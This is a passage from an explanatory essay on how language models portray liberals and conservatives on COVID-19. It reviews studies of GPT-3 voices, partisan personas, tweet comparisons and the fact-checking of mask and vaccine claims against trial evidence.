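All four groups of reasons for mask mandates had liberal majorities. The majority was slight for appeals to party or ideology ("I think the Republicans have been wrong about this issue") and for remarks about how the virus spreads ("when people sneeze or cough, they spread the virus"). It was larger for protecting public health, and largest for the idea that "the government has a responsibility to protect the public". The prompt probably contributed to the appeals to party, since the liberal priming immediately before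 them included an attack on the Republicans.

The three groups of reasons against mandates all had conservative majorities. Opposition to mandates as such ("the government should not be allowed to force people to wear masks") had the largest, followed by doubts about whether masks work ("a face mask is not going to stop you from getting sick") and then appeals to personal and political freedom ("the freedom to choose is an important right").

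These majorities are weak evidence that the two voices' reasons differ. The conservative voice opposed mandates more often, so it gave more of the reasons against them. Every group would have had a conservative majority even if both voices had given the same reasons in the same proportions.

Some invented numbers show what the majorities can hide. Suppose each voice produces 1,500 reasons, of which 900 oppose mandates in the conservative voice and 300 in the liberal one:

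| Reason against mandates | Conservative voice | Liberal voice | Conservative share of the group | Share of conservative opposition | Share of liberal opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government overreach | 450 | 90 | 83% | 50% | 30% |
| Masks don't work | 270 | 90 | 75% | 30% | 30% |
| Personal freedom | 180 | 120 | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| All | 900 | 300 | 75% | 100% | 100% |

The freedom group is 60% conservative, yet the liberal voice appeals to freedom twice as often when it opposes a mandate. Anyone trying to guess a text's party from its reason needs the group's make-up. Anyone asking how each party argues for a given stance needs the last two columns. To convert one into the other, divide the odds within the group by the odds among all texts with that stance:

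$$\frac{P(r\mid C)}{P(r\mid L)}=\frac{P(C\mid r)\,/\,P(L\mid r)}{P(C)\,/\,P(L)}$$

$C$ and $L$ are the conservative and liberal voices, $r$ is the reason, and all probabilities are for texts that oppose mandates. When the reason is freedom, the ratio is (0.6/0.4) ÷ (0.75/0.25), or 0.5.

Something similar must have happened in the real data. The conservative share of all the opposing reasons is an average of the groups' shares, weighted by group size, so the least conservative group, freedom, has to fall below it. Freedom therefore made up a larger share of GPT-3's reasons for opposing mask mandates when it wrote as a liberal than when it wrote as a conservative. Kozlowski and colleagues write that conservative prompts disproportionately emphasize individual liberty. That may well be true of all the text together, because GPT-3 opposed mandates much more often in the conservative voice. (In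 the invented example, 12% of all conservative-voiced reasons and 8% of all liberal-voiced ones appeal to freedom.) The result also depends on how the reasons are grouped. "The government should not be allowed to force people" is arguably about freedom too, and if the overreach and freedom groups in the example are merged, they account for 70% of the opposition in each voice.

The same reasoning changes how the vaccine results should be read. Kozlowski and colleagues call duty a nonpartisan reason for getting vaccinated because the liberal and conservative voices gave it nearly equally often. But the liberal voice chose vaccination more often, so the conservative voice cited duty at a higher rate when it did choose vaccination. Duty was the most characteristically conservative reason for getting the shot. The liberal voice refused less often but still supplied most of the refusals based on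 safety and efficacy worries, so it must have cited those worries at a much higher rate when it refused.

A reason can be characteristic of a party without being common in it. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, use the ratio on the left of the equation above to define how "representative" an attribute is of a group. Their example is red hair, which seems typical of people of Irish descent because it is even rarer elsewhere, though only about 10% of them have it. They found that when guessing the parties' positions, several models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, exaggerated them more than human respondents did. If models treat reasons the same way, conservative-voiced text could overrepresent accusations that the CDC lies simply because liberals seldom make them.

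### Do masks work?

When asked directly whether masks slow the spread of the virus, GPT-3 gave answers that did not differ significantly between its liberal and conservative voices. But when giving reasons, it explained in the liberal voice that masks capture respiratory droplets, while in the conservative voice it expressed doubt that masks protect anyone. Kozlowski and colleagues call this "curious" but do not discuss it further.

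The factual claims most likely follow from the stance. Once a text has called a mask mandate a terrible idea, the natural way to continue "This is because" is with a supporting reason, and "masks don't work" is an obvious one for any speaker. A difference in stance can therefore produce a difference in factual claims without any disagreement about masks. In the invented table, the two voices are equally likely to say that masks don't work when they oppose mandates, but the conservative voice opposes mandates three times as often. As a result, it says that masks don't work in 18% of all its texts, compared with 6% for the liberal voice.

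The direct question may also have been a poor test, and the similarity scores might have missed a real difference. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by giving both voices the same verdict, such as "A mask mandate is a terrible idea", and then asking for reasons. If the conservative voice still disputed masks more often, stance alone could not be the explanation.

### The failed forecast about fear

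The most conservative reasons for fearing the virus described it as a threat to national security, including the claim that it was "a biological weapon released by China to attack America". The next most conservative group cited its deadliness. One text in this group claimed that it "has killed about 60% of those infected", a figure that is far too high for COVID-19 and may come from older writing about bird flu. Another group, also mostly conservative, described the virus as mutating too fast for science to keep up. Complaints that the authorities "are not competent to handle the situation" were somewhat more liberal. The most liberal group combined stories about infected relatives with expressions of trust in experts.

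Among the reasons for not being afraid, comparisons with familiar illnesses such as flu came about equally from the liberal and conservative voices. Three groups of reasons leaned slightly liberal: that the pandemic was a political ploy, that the virus was probably harmless, and that the media were stirring up panic. Confidence in the authorities, as in "I put my trust in the government and their scientists", leaned most liberal.

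Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that the association between liberals and institutional trust, which had helped the forecasts about vaccines, led to wrong forecasts here. A person who trusts government scientists has reason both to accept their vaccine and to feel safe. The researchers add that if leaders had framed COVID-19 as a foreign attack, a cautious response would have suited conservative ideology.

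The first suggestion is convincing, partly because Gallup's March 2020 survey shows where the association did not hold. Whatever general trust Democrats had in government did not extend to Donald Trump's administration, and the prompt did not name the president during the pandemic. The suggestion about a foreign attack is harder to assess, because with ten groups of reasons, a researcher could have found a plausible explanation for either result. Adding the president's name to the prompt would test the first idea, and removing any hint of a foreign origin would test the second.

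### Would other categories give a different picture?

K-means assigns each text to exactly one group, even when the text combines several appeals. The label "Personal freedom and skepticism" covers two appeals. "Personal Experiences & Beliefs", GPT-4's label for the most liberal reasons to fear the virus, is so vague that Kozlowski and colleagues had to explain what was in the group. Their significance tests are also flawed because they compare each group with the most conservative group on its side. Choosing a benchmark for being extreme makes the other groups look more liberal than they should.

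Sorting by hand would still require judgment. In *The Moral Debater*, by Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues (2022), a program labeled arguments by the moral concern they expressed, and two of the researchers checked 100 of the labels. Both accepted 44 and both rejected 23, so they agreed on 67. Cohen's kappa was 0.32, which implies that they would have agreed on about 51 by chance alone.

A researcher can also start from categories psychologists have already defined. The most popular set comes from moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgments to five basic concerns. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes care as sensitivity to suffering, fairness as rewarding cooperation and punishing cheating, and purity as an ideal of cleanliness and self-control rooted in disgust and reverence. The other two are loyalty to one's group and respect for authority.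 In U.S. studies, liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five more evenly.

Simmons (2022), in *Moral Mimicry*, applied these categories to text from GPT-3, two GPT-3.5 models and Meta's OPT. The prompts used 3,000 short scenarios, which were not chosen for being about COVID-19. Each model had to explain why the action in each scenario was moral, and separately why it was immoral, once with a liberal identity and once with a conservative one, for a total of 12,000 prompts per model. Because the prompt dictated the verdict, differences between the liberal and conservative explanations could not come from differences in stance, which is an advantage over the COVID-19 experiment.

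To identify the appeals, Simmons counted words from three published dictionaries that link words to foundations. The score for foundation $f$ is its share of all the moral words in a text:

$$P(f)=\frac{w_f}{\sum_{f'} w_{f'}}$$

Suppose a liberal explanation contains three care words, one fairness word and one authority word, while the matching conservative explanation contains two care words, one fairness word and two authority words. Care words make up 60% of the moral words in the liberal explanation and 40% in the conservative one, an effect of 20 points. Authority words make up 20% in the liberal explanation and 40% in the conservative one, an effect of the same size in the opposite direction.

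Five foundations, four models and three dictionaries gave 60 average effects. In 49 of them, the identity shifted the vocabulary in the direction that research on people predicts, and the 11 exceptions were all smaller than one percentage point. The 60 results are far from independent, because the dictionaries scored the same texts. The shares must also add up to 100%, so when the share of care words rises, the share for at least one other foundation must fall. The models also differed more than individual people did from the human consensus on which foundations fit a scenario.

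This coding would miss much of what the clusters picked up in arguments about vaccines and mask mandates. Simmons left out liberty, which some psychologists count as a sixth foundation, because the dictionaries did not cover it. "The freedom to choose is an important right" would therefore score nothing or count toward some other foundation. Simmons also merged each foundation's positive and negative words, so respect for authority and defiance of it both raise the authority score. Yet trust versus distrust of authorities was one of the main partisan contrasts on COVID-19. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) uses six foundations, including liberty, to capture libertarian intuitions that the five-foundation version overlooks. A study of pandemic text should also include liberty, and it should score trust in authorities separately from distrust.

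The theory would also have led analysts to expect the wrong reasons. According to the theory, conservatives care more than liberals about authority and purity, but Kozlowski and colleagues report that respect for authority, fear of threat and the need for order seldom appeared among GPT-3's reasons. An analyst who looked only for the expected categories could have missed that conservative-voiced text mostly expressed suspicion of the authorities in question. Clustering is better for finding appeals nobody anticipated, but fixed categories are better for comparing models, topics or studies, because a group called "freedom" in one cluster analysis may not match a group with that name in another.

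Dictionaries are also imprecise. Alshomary and colleagues used a word-counting method as a comparison, and it assigned all five moral foundations to most arguments. According to *MFTCXplain* (2025), earlier research found that the link between people's use of moral words and their moral concerns was inconsistent across foundations.

Other researchers have had models fill in questionnaires about moral foundations instead of writing arguments. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave a standard 30-question inventory to several versions of GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM. With no political prompt, most of the models came closest to conservative respondents. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) found that even simulated GPT "liberals" were closer to human conservatives than to human liberals, although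 they were less conservative than the simulated conservatives. The resemblance might not reflect a political lean, because conservatives give the five foundations fairly equal weight, and a model that rates nearly everything as relevant would do the same.

Assigning a model a political persona can also make its moral choices more partisan than people's. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) used dilemmas about whose lives a self-driving car should spare. People's choices were similar whatever their politics, but those of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 shifted sharply with the assigned persona. GPT-4o tended to favor people of higher social status when given a conservative persona and people of lower status when given a progressive one.

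### Did the reasons produce the answers?

GPT-3 wrote each verdict before the reason, so each reason is a likely continuation of the priming and the verdict together. Kozlowski and colleagues acknowledge that the reason may not be what led to the verdict. They compare it to a person's explanation of an earlier answer, which shows what the person considers plausible and acceptable to an audience even if the real cause was something else. The reasons can therefore be used to study which arguments a model associates with each party, but they don't establish that distrust of the CDC made the conservative voice refuse the vaccine.

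They note that settling the question would require examining the model's internal activity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that recovered moral foundations from this kind of activity, particularly in the middle layers. But information can be present in a model without affecting its answer.

A simpler approach is to give the model a value first and then observe what it does. Abdulhai and colleagues prompted GPT-3 to prioritize a particular moral foundation and then asked it to donate to the charity Save the Children. It gave 39% less when prompted to prioritize avoiding harm than when prompted to prioritize loyalty. The value affected the decision, but not in the direction most people would have guessed. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) extends this approach to politics by assigning a model a moral value and then measuring its political position.

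A COVID-19 version would be easy to run. The researcher would add "I trust government scientists" to both the liberal and the conservative priming, and "I distrust government scientists" to a second pair, before asking about the vaccine. If differences in trust explain the partisan gap, the gap should shrink considerably when both primings within each pair express the same level of trust.

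## Comparing generated text with what partisans wrote

GPT-3's reasons show which arguments the model associated with each party, but not whether real Democrats and Republicans argue that way. A researcher needs text or survey answers from real partisans to find that out.

Suppose 40% of real Republicans' posts about mask mandates mention freedom, and 15% of real Democrats' posts do. A model that produces the same percentages matches the real difference, and one that produces 80% and 5% exaggerates it. A model can get both percentages right and still produce a caricature if all its Republican-voiced posts about freedom repeat one slogan. Someone who reads only the generated posts can't tell whether they match, exaggerate or caricature what partisans wrote.

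Readers' impressions of how the other party sounds are a poor substitute for data from its members. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 248 Democrats guessed, on average, that Republicans would score 2.16 on a five-point scale of pro-environmental attitudes, but 252 Republicans rated themselves 3.73 on average. A Democratic reader could therefore easily find a caricature of a Republican convincing. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were much closer (3.96, against an actual 4.15).

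### The tone of tweets about COVID-19

In *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (2024), He, Guo and colleagues compared tweets written by 36 language models with about nine million real ones. The models, which include GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now several generations old, so the results are best read as a record of earlier models.

The real tweets were posted by users in the United States from January 2020 to December 2021. The researchers inferred each user's political leaning from the news outlets the user linked to, using bias ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. A user who mostly shared left-leaning outlets counted as liberal. The researchers used keywords to sort the tweets into five issues (the virus's origins, lockdowns, masks, education and vaccines) and 26 narrower topics. The topic of mask mandates and policies had 323,600 liberal tweets and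 77,570 conservative ones.

Each model wrote 2,000 tweets per topic from default prompts such as "Share your thoughts on [topic] in a tweet", and additional tweets from prompts that asked for a liberal or a conservative viewpoint. Each kind of prompt had ten wordings. One program scored every human and generated tweet for 11 emotions, including anger, disgust and optimism. Another scored them for the five moral foundations and their opposites, such as care and harm.

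These scores measure tone rather than stance. One tweet might call a mask a badge of honor, and another might mourn people who died because others refused to wear one. Both support masks but express very different emotions.

To compare two sets of tweets, He and colleagues turned each set's scores into a distribution and calculated

$$S=1-\sqrt{\tfrac12 D(P\,\Vert\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\Vert\,M)},\qquad D(P\,\Vert\,M)=\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}$$

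$P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions and $M$ is their average. The square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance. $S$ is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. For emotions, the researchers first adjusted the distributions so that confusing joy with love mattered less than confusing joy with anger.

The baseline for similarity was the value of $S$ between liberals' and conservatives' own tweets. Nearly every model scored below it, so the generated tweets were further in tone from either group than the two groups were from each other. Every model's default text on COVID-19 was closer to liberals' tweets than to conservatives', but the models showed no consistent lean on abortion.

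Prompting models to write as liberals or conservatives helped only partly. Eight of the 12 assistant models moved closer to the group named in the prompt, while the base models hardly changed. Even when the assistant models wrote about COVID-19 as conservatives, their tone remained closer to liberals' tweets.

In the mask-mandate results, which the paper presents for GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 chat model, default and liberal-voiced text contained much less anger and disgust than human tweets and much more optimism. It also expressed more care and loyalty, and less harm and subversion. Conservative-voiced text was spread more evenly across the emotions, including the negative ones, which brought it closer to both liberals' and conservatives' tweets.

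He and colleagues read this as an implicit bias that associates conservatives with negative emotions. That may be right, but the conservative-voiced text was also the more realistic. Real liberals and conservatives were both angry about mask mandates, while the default text was strangely cheerful.

A positive tone alone could make the generated text appear to lean liberal. In the invented figures below, every tweet is either negative or positive, and real conservatives' tweets are somewhat more negative than real liberals' tweets.

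| Text | Negative in tone | Similarity to liberals' tweets | Similarity to conservatives' tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals' tweets | 60% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Conservatives' tweets | 70% | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Default model text | 20% | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Conservative-voiced model text | 45% | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The imaginary model has no political lean by default and is merely too positive, yet it falls short of the yardstick and sits closer to liberals. When asked to write as a conservative, it moves toward both groups and stays closer to liberals by about the same margin. He et al. suggest a different explanation for the skew. Models learned about COVID-19 largely from social media, where liberal views dominate, whereas people have argued about abortion elsewhere for much longer. A researcher could test the two explanations by comparing only the negative tweets from each source. If the models' negative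 tweets were still closer to liberals', excess positivity would not fully explain the skew.

### Training a model on partisans' posts

The same group had already tried a more laborious method in *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies* (2023). He, Guo and colleagues further trained a Llama 2 chat model on 4.7 million tweets from each side. They paired each tweet with an instruction to generate a liberal or conservative perspective, sometimes on a named subject such as China. They then gave the model the same kind of instruction about COVID-19 issues and collected 1,000 responses on each issue. They compared real tweets with these responses and with responses from the original model, which received the prompt but not the extra training.

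The table shows $D$ from the formula above, calculated directly between the generated and real tweets, for four of the issues. Each cell gives the value before and after training, and a lower value means the generated tweets are closer to the real ones.

| Issue | Stance, liberal | Stance, conservative | Moral tone, liberal | Moral tone, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdowns | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.12 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.08 | 0.63 → 0.08 |
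| Masking | 0.16 → 0.03 | 0.10 → 0.01 | 0.64 → 0.31 | 0.77 → 0.27 |
| Schools | 0.30 → 0.23 | 0.29 → 0.17 | 0.25 → 0.12 | 0.58 → 0.24 |
| Vaccines | 0.06 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.12 | 0.48 → 0.18 | 0.53 → 0.48 |

Compared with prompting alone, training mainly improved the moral tone. The original model's mix of stances was already fairly close to the real one on most issues, but its moral language was far off for both sides, and training brought it closer in every case. The paper has no comparable table of emotions for COVID-19, but its abortion results show that training can improve a model's match to a group's tone while worsening its match to the group's stances. On five abortion topics, training brought the emotional tone closer for both sides but moved the conservative stance further from the real one on four of the five.

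The match between generated text and conservatives' tweets about vaccines barely improved. The training tweets end on April 10, 2020, months before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, so they could not have contained much of the later argument about vaccines. But the match with liberals' tweets improved despite the same cutoff, so the cutoff can't fully explain the conservative result.

The paper also reports how often the model correctly predicted which side was more likely to take each stance. Those figures are best ignored for COVID-19, because for all four issues in the table they are identical to the figures for moral foundations, which looks like a copying error.

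Later work makes training look less promising. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine models imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, then trained a classifier to tell the imitations from real replies. Even after the researchers optimized the models' output, the classifier was right 70–80% of the time, and emotional tone remained one of the best clues. Neither further training on users' posts nor describing the user in the prompt made the replies more realistic. Base models were harder to detect than their assistant versions, which fits the idea that training as an assistant makes text unnaturally pleasant. The two results are compatible because matching the average tone of a thousand tweets is easier than writing one reply that could pass for a particular person's.

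### How good is Twitter as a baseline?

Tweets are a sensible baseline for generated tweets, but a much weaker one for public opinion. People who post about mask mandates probably feel more strongly about them than people who don't, so a model could match conservatives' tweets perfectly and still misrepresent Republican voters. Each tweet also counts once, so someone who posted 500 times has 500 times the influence of someone who posted once.

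Liberals wrote about four times as many tweets on mask mandates as conservatives did. This imbalance does not directly distort the results, because He and colleagues compared the models with each group separately. A comparison with all the tweets together would mostly measure similarity to liberals.

Link sharing is a rough sign of party. It can't classify users who never share news, and it can mislabel people who share an article to attack it. A conservative by this measure may also not be a Republican. Such errors make the two human groups look more alike than they are. Suppose 60% of liberals' tweets and 70% of conservatives' are negative, and 10% of the tweets in each group really belong to the other. The measured figures become 61% and 69%, so a 10-point difference shrinks to eight. The models are judged against the similarity between the groups, so mislabeling sets a stricter standard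 and makes the models look worse. The 2023 study also classified the users behind its training tweets by the political accounts they followed, but those behind its test tweets by the links they shared.

Surveys avoid most of these problems because they record each person's party and can sample the whole population. But they capture people's positions rather than how they argue.

### Do partisan personas exaggerate?

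A persona is a description of the person a model should speak as, such as a 45-year-old woman who is a strong Republican. Models are generally good at matching the persona's political side. In *Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations* (2024), at least 86% of simulated Twitter users kept the political leaning of the real user they imitated. Models' errors are usually in how strongly partisan they make the text.

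Jeoung and colleagues, who had models guess where the parties stand on ten political questions, estimated the size of the exaggeration with

$$\text{guess for Republicans}=R+\gamma\,(R-D)$$

$R$ and $D$ are the average positions that real Republicans and Democrats gave for themselves, and $\gamma$ is 0 when the guess is accurate. On average, $\gamma$ was 0.89 for GPT-4, 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and 0.44 for human guessers. If real Democrats averaged 3 and real Republicans 5 on a seven-point scale, people would typically place Republicans at about 5.9 and GPT-4 would place them at about 6.8. The values varied widely between questions. Guessers were asked where the *party* stands, and party leaders may well be more extreme than their voters. That could account for some of the exaggeration, but not for the difference between models and people, because both were asked the same question.

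Newer models still have this problem. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), Bang, Kim and Min gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents and had the models answer the same questions, none of which concerned COVID-19. The figures below are for a survey about subjects such as climate, taxes and veterans' care. A value of 1 would match the human answers.

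| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of answers within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

The wider gap and the narrower spread compound each other. With two parties of equal size, the share of variation that party explains is

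$$\frac{g^2/4}{g^2/4+\sigma^2}$$

where $g$ is the gap between the parties' averages and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within each. If both equal 1 among real people, party explains 20% of the variation. Multiply the gap by 2.23 and the spread by 0.41, as GPT-6.1-Sol did, and party explains 88%. In such a simulation, hardly any Republican would support a mask mandate and hardly any Democrat would oppose one.

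GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three, gave the answers furthest from the human ones on every measure. The procedure may partly explain this, since the model answered all of a persona's questions at once, which might have encouraged consistency.

Making a model's answers more random restores some variety, but the personas then often gave different answers when asked again, whereas real people mostly give the same answer ten days later. With one model, the personas were only 33–59% as consistent as real people. Bang and colleagues had more success when they gave each persona lasting traits, such as little interest in politics or a view on taxes that differs from their party's, but the simulated public was still less realistic than a second sample of real people would have been.

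The exaggeration also depends on what the persona includes. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos built personas from respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, with lines such as "You love Democrats" for people who had rated a party very highly. On a 100-point scale, the personas preferred their own party to the other by 15 points more than the respondents had. Removing the lines about love and hate reduced this preference to the level in the survey. But the personas still almost always described the other party's members as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and these descriptions became less common only when the researchers also removed the line stating the persona's party. No version was realistic on every measure. The hostile priming in the GPT-3 experiment may likewise have widened the gap between its two voices.

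The closest study of written posts is *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025). Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues had six models reply to tweets about the 2024 election in place of 1,186 real users. They gave each model either a score for the user's political leaning or the user's profile and 30 past tweets. With only the score, about 45% of DeepSeek's replies for Republican users were pro-Republican. With the profile and past tweets, that rose to 95%.

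The higher figure may indicate worse imitation. Real partisans often post replies that support neither party, so a simulated Republican who takes the party's side every time is less realistic than one who sometimes doesn't. The problem was greatest for users with no clear leaning. DeepSeek's replies for them were neutral 71% of the time when it had only the score, but 13% of the time when it had their tweets.

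The models also overused each side's symbols. About 13% of the real replies contained an emoji and 4% a hashtag, while over 49% of Mistral's contained them. The rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in real ones, and some campaign hashtags 10 to 15 times as often. Across many replies, the models' vocabulary was more repetitive than people's. Nudo and colleagues found that the models caricatured users on both sides, but right-leaning users more. Models that had seen a user's past tweets often wrote replies more toxic than most of those tweets, so real anger in the prompt can make a model's text too hostile, even though its default text is unnaturally cheerful.

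Few of these tests concern vaccines. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) notes that research on personas has rarely examined opinions about health. One exception, *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior* (2025), compared simulated publics with a real survey in which 45% of people were hesitant about vaccination. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 missed that level by more than 20%, possibly because of a bias toward accepting vaccines. An overall error like that could hide an exaggerated party gap, because a model might make Republicans too hesitant and everyone else far too willing.

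### Personas reacting to messages and to each other

Models can also play partisans who read messages instead of writing them. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues had six small open models rate how likely they were to endorse a text, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). Half the texts used a persuasion technique (slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear and prejudice). The models answered as a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user.

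| Texts | Typical user | Left-leaning user | Right-leaning user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets without persuasion techniques | 2.92 | 3.36 | 3.43 |
| Tweets with persuasion techniques | 2.10 | 2.41 | 3.43 |
| News without persuasion techniques | 3.18 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| News with persuasion techniques | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.55 |

The left-leaning and right-leaning personas gave ordinary tweets nearly the same ratings, but their ratings differed by a full point on tweets with persuasion techniques. Almost all of the change came from the left-leaning persona, which rated those tweets lower, while the right-leaning one did not. The pattern was weaker in news articles.

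The study can't establish that the models treat right-wing users as easier to manipulate, because the tweets were about the war in Ukraine and the two sets may have differed in the positions they took as well as in their rhetoric. No real left-leaning or right-leaning people rated the same texts, so the one-point gap could be accurate, exaggerated or wrong. It may not apply to the pandemic either, since the personas differed less, or less consistently, on some topics, including news about disease outbreaks.

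A persona can also weaken over a conversation. In *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* (2026), Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello paired models assigned the same strong opinion on one of eight subjects, such as health care or climate change, and let them exchange 20 messages. Conservative pairs often produced liberal messages, even though both models started on the same side. Liberal pairs produced conservative messages much less often. When the same models answered a questionnaire about their views, most gave answers that matched their personas.

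The drift may be smaller than it sounds. Coppolillo and colleagues scored each conversation by its most deviant message and rewrote the persona whenever another model, acting as judge, detected a change of opinion, so one misjudged message could alter the rest of the conversation. The results also varied with the judge. In 50 conversations about climate change between liberal personas, one judge found no drift toward conservative views and another found it in 30%. But both found drift in more than 90% of the conversations between conservative personas, so conservative personas probably do drift more than liberal ones. A conservative persona may therefore exaggerate conservatives' views in a single answer and abandon them a few messages later.

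## Separating factual claims from political positions

A model can imitate Republicans or Democrats closely and still make false claims, because real partisans make them too. Comparing its text with tweets or survey answers won't catch these errors, so someone also has to check the facts.

### Splitting a paragraph into claims

The job is easier in small steps:

1. Break each sentence into its smallest statements. "Masks work, so stores should require them" contains two.
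2. Set aside stances and appeals, because only factual claims get a rating.
3. Make the other statements precise by adding which masks, people, outcome and period they concern.
4. Rate each one as supported, contradicted or unsettled, and note the date and the evidence.

Suppose a model writes these two paragraphs about a county's stores:

> The county should require masks in stores. Surgical masks catch some of the virus that infected people breathe out. A mask protects you better than a vaccine does. Mandates have saved thousands of lives, and nobody should have to risk their life to buy groceries.

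> The county should leave masks to the customer. A leading review of randomized trials found no clear benefit from promoting masks. Masks also starve the wearer of oxygen. Mandates never saved a single life, and adults have a right to decide which risks to take.

| Statement | Side | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The county should require masks | For | None (stance) |
| Surgical masks catch some of the virus | For | Supported |
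| A mask protects better than a vaccine | For | Contradicted |
| Mandates have saved thousands of lives | For | Unsettled |
| Nobody should have to risk their life to buy groceries | For | None (appeal to safety) |
| The county should leave masks to the customer | Against | None (stance) |
| A leading review found no clear benefit from promoting masks | Against | Supported |
| Masks starve the wearer of oxygen | Against | Contradicted |
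| Mandates never saved a single life | Against | Unsettled |
| Adults have a right to decide which risks to take | Against | None (appeal to freedom) |

The paragraphs take opposite stances but are equally accurate. A checker who scores one of them much lower is probably rating its politics.

Existing label schemes can help separate factual claims from political positions. Dhanuka, Poddar and Ghosh (2025), in *Utilising Large Language Models for Generating Effective Counter Arguments to Anti-Vaccine Tweets*, used about 10,000 tweets that were already labelled by the concerns they raised. The labels separate objections to mandates from claims that vaccines don't work, cause side effects or were rushed, and one tweet can have several labels. But they then had GPT-4o mini write rebuttals to a random sample of the tweets and described this as countering misinformation, although a tweet that objects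 only to compulsion may not contain any.

### What the mask trials found

"Masks work" can mean that a mask blocks virus, that asking people to wear masks reduces infections, or that legally requiring masks reduces infections. The evidence is strongest for the first claim. *Respiratory virus shedding in exhaled breath and efficacy of face masks* (Leung et al., 2020) reports that, among people with seasonal coronaviruses, virus was found in fine airborne particles in 4 of 10 breath samples from those without masks and in none of 11 from those wearing surgical masks.

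The claim about oxygen is easy to test. In *Peripheral Oxygen Saturation in Older Persons Wearing Nonmedical Face Masks in Community Settings*, Chan, Li and Hirsh (2020) measured the blood oxygen of 25 people aged 65 or older. It averaged 96.1% before they put on a mask and 96.5% while they wore it.

Three randomized trials from the pandemic years tested whether encouraging people to wear masks keeps them healthy:

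| Trial | Size | What the mask group received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2020 | 6,024 adults | Surgical masks and advice to wear them outside the home | 1.8% infected, against 2.1% without the advice |
| Bangladesh, 2020–21 | 342,183 adults in 600 villages | Free masks and a campaign to promote them | 9.5% fewer symptomatic infections |
| Norway, 2023 | 4,647 adults | A request to wear surgical masks in public for two weeks | 8.9% reported respiratory symptoms, against 12.2% |

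None of these results is conclusive. In the Danish trial (Bundgaard et al., 2021), the margin of error ran from 46% fewer infections to 23% more, and only 46% of the mask group said they had followed the advice fully. The Bangladesh trial (Abaluck et al., 2022) found clearer benefits from surgical masks than from cloth ones, but the campaign also led people to keep slightly more distance from each other. In the Norwegian trial (Solberg et al., 2024), participants reported their own symptoms and knew which group they were in.

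These trials measure the effect of promoting masks, which is smaller than the effect of wearing them. The Bangladesh campaign raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42%. If masks caused all of the benefit, and the benefit grows in proportion to the share of people wearing them, universal masking would cut symptomatic infections by a little under a third compared with no masking. This is a rough extrapolation, since no village in the trial had everyone wearing a mask.

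The review mentioned in the second paragraph is *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* (Jefferson et al., 2023), published by Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence. It pooled trials of surgical masks, most of which studied flu-like illness before the pandemic. People in the mask groups had 1.01 times the other groups' risk of laboratory-confirmed infection, with a margin of error from 0.72 to 1.42.

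According to the Cochrane review, masks probably make "little or no difference", and Jefferson told an interviewer that there was "just no evidence that they make any difference". Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, responded that it was inaccurate and misleading to say the review showed that masks don't work. She said it had examined whether *promoting* masks slows the spread of viruses, and that the results were inconclusive.

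Soares-Weiser's reading fits the numbers better. A range from 28% fewer infections to 42% more doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit, especially when many people in the mask groups didn't wear masks. But the range also doesn't support the claim that trials have proved community masking effective.

Evidence on mask mandates is weaker still, because no one has randomly assigned them. Guy and colleagues (2021), at the CDC, found that daily growth in cases was 0.5 percentage points lower in the first 20 days after a mandate took effect in a U.S. county and 1.8 points lower after 81 to 100 days. People may have become more careful at the same time for other reasons, such as alarm at rising local cases. Neither the claim that mandates saved "thousands of lives" nor the claim that they "never saved a single life" has firm support.

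### What the vaccines do

In Pfizer's original trial, which had about 43,500 participants, Polack and colleagues (2020) counted 8 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. The groups were almost the same size, so the efficacy was

$$1-\frac{\text{risk with vaccine}}{\text{risk without vaccine}}\approx 1-\frac{8}{162}\approx 95\%$$

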